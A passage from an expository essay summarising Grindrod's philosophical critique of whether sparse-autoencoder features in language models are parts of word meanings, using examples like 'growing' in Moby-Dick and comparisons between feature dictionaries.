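Grindrod answers with an analogy in which someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and one can rebuild the words by recombining them. The columns are parts of the printed words, but we can't learn anything from them about what the words mean. Likewise, features can add up to an activation vector without being parts of a meaning. Their interpretability is some evidence that they are parts of a meaning, but Grindrod thinks the actual features fit that role badly.

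He looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using Bricken and colleagues' dictionary. Only four features contribute noticeably: one each for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that often precede "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the feature for "grow" supplies nearly all of the meaning that the decomposition was supposed to explain. In a random sample from another dictionary, he finds features for roofing materials, aviation regulations and a keyword in computer code, which are too specific to be basic parts of other meanings.

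Grindrod also takes up an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the meaning of "red" contained "coloured" as a part, removing that part should leave another possible meaning, but whatever distinguishes red from other colours seems to involve colour already. Features that vary in strength raise a further problem, because it is unclear what halving the royal part of "king" would mean. Grindrod does not claim to solve either problem.

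Grindrod concludes that features have the same status as words and take part in the same network of similarities. This requires a countable number of features, but there is always another direction between any two. He replies that most of the directions in between mean nothing. We would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, for example. He allows that some meanings are continuous. The line-counting curve is a clear case, since a position between the 40th and 50th characters is as meaningful as either.

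Peng and colleagues' theory, if it is right, would show that there is one best way to divide activations into directions. Each direction could still get its meaning from its relations to others. The two features that fired on "green" are a reason to think those relations matter, since they could be distinguished by their connections but not by their feature pages.

If relations between features matter, dictionaries could also be compared by which features are near each other. Grindrod describes a similar practice for words, treating two spaces as giving a word the same meaning to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both. Two dictionaries could agree in this sense even if their vectors pointed in different directions. Paulo and Belrose would miss such agreement because they matched features one at a time by direction.
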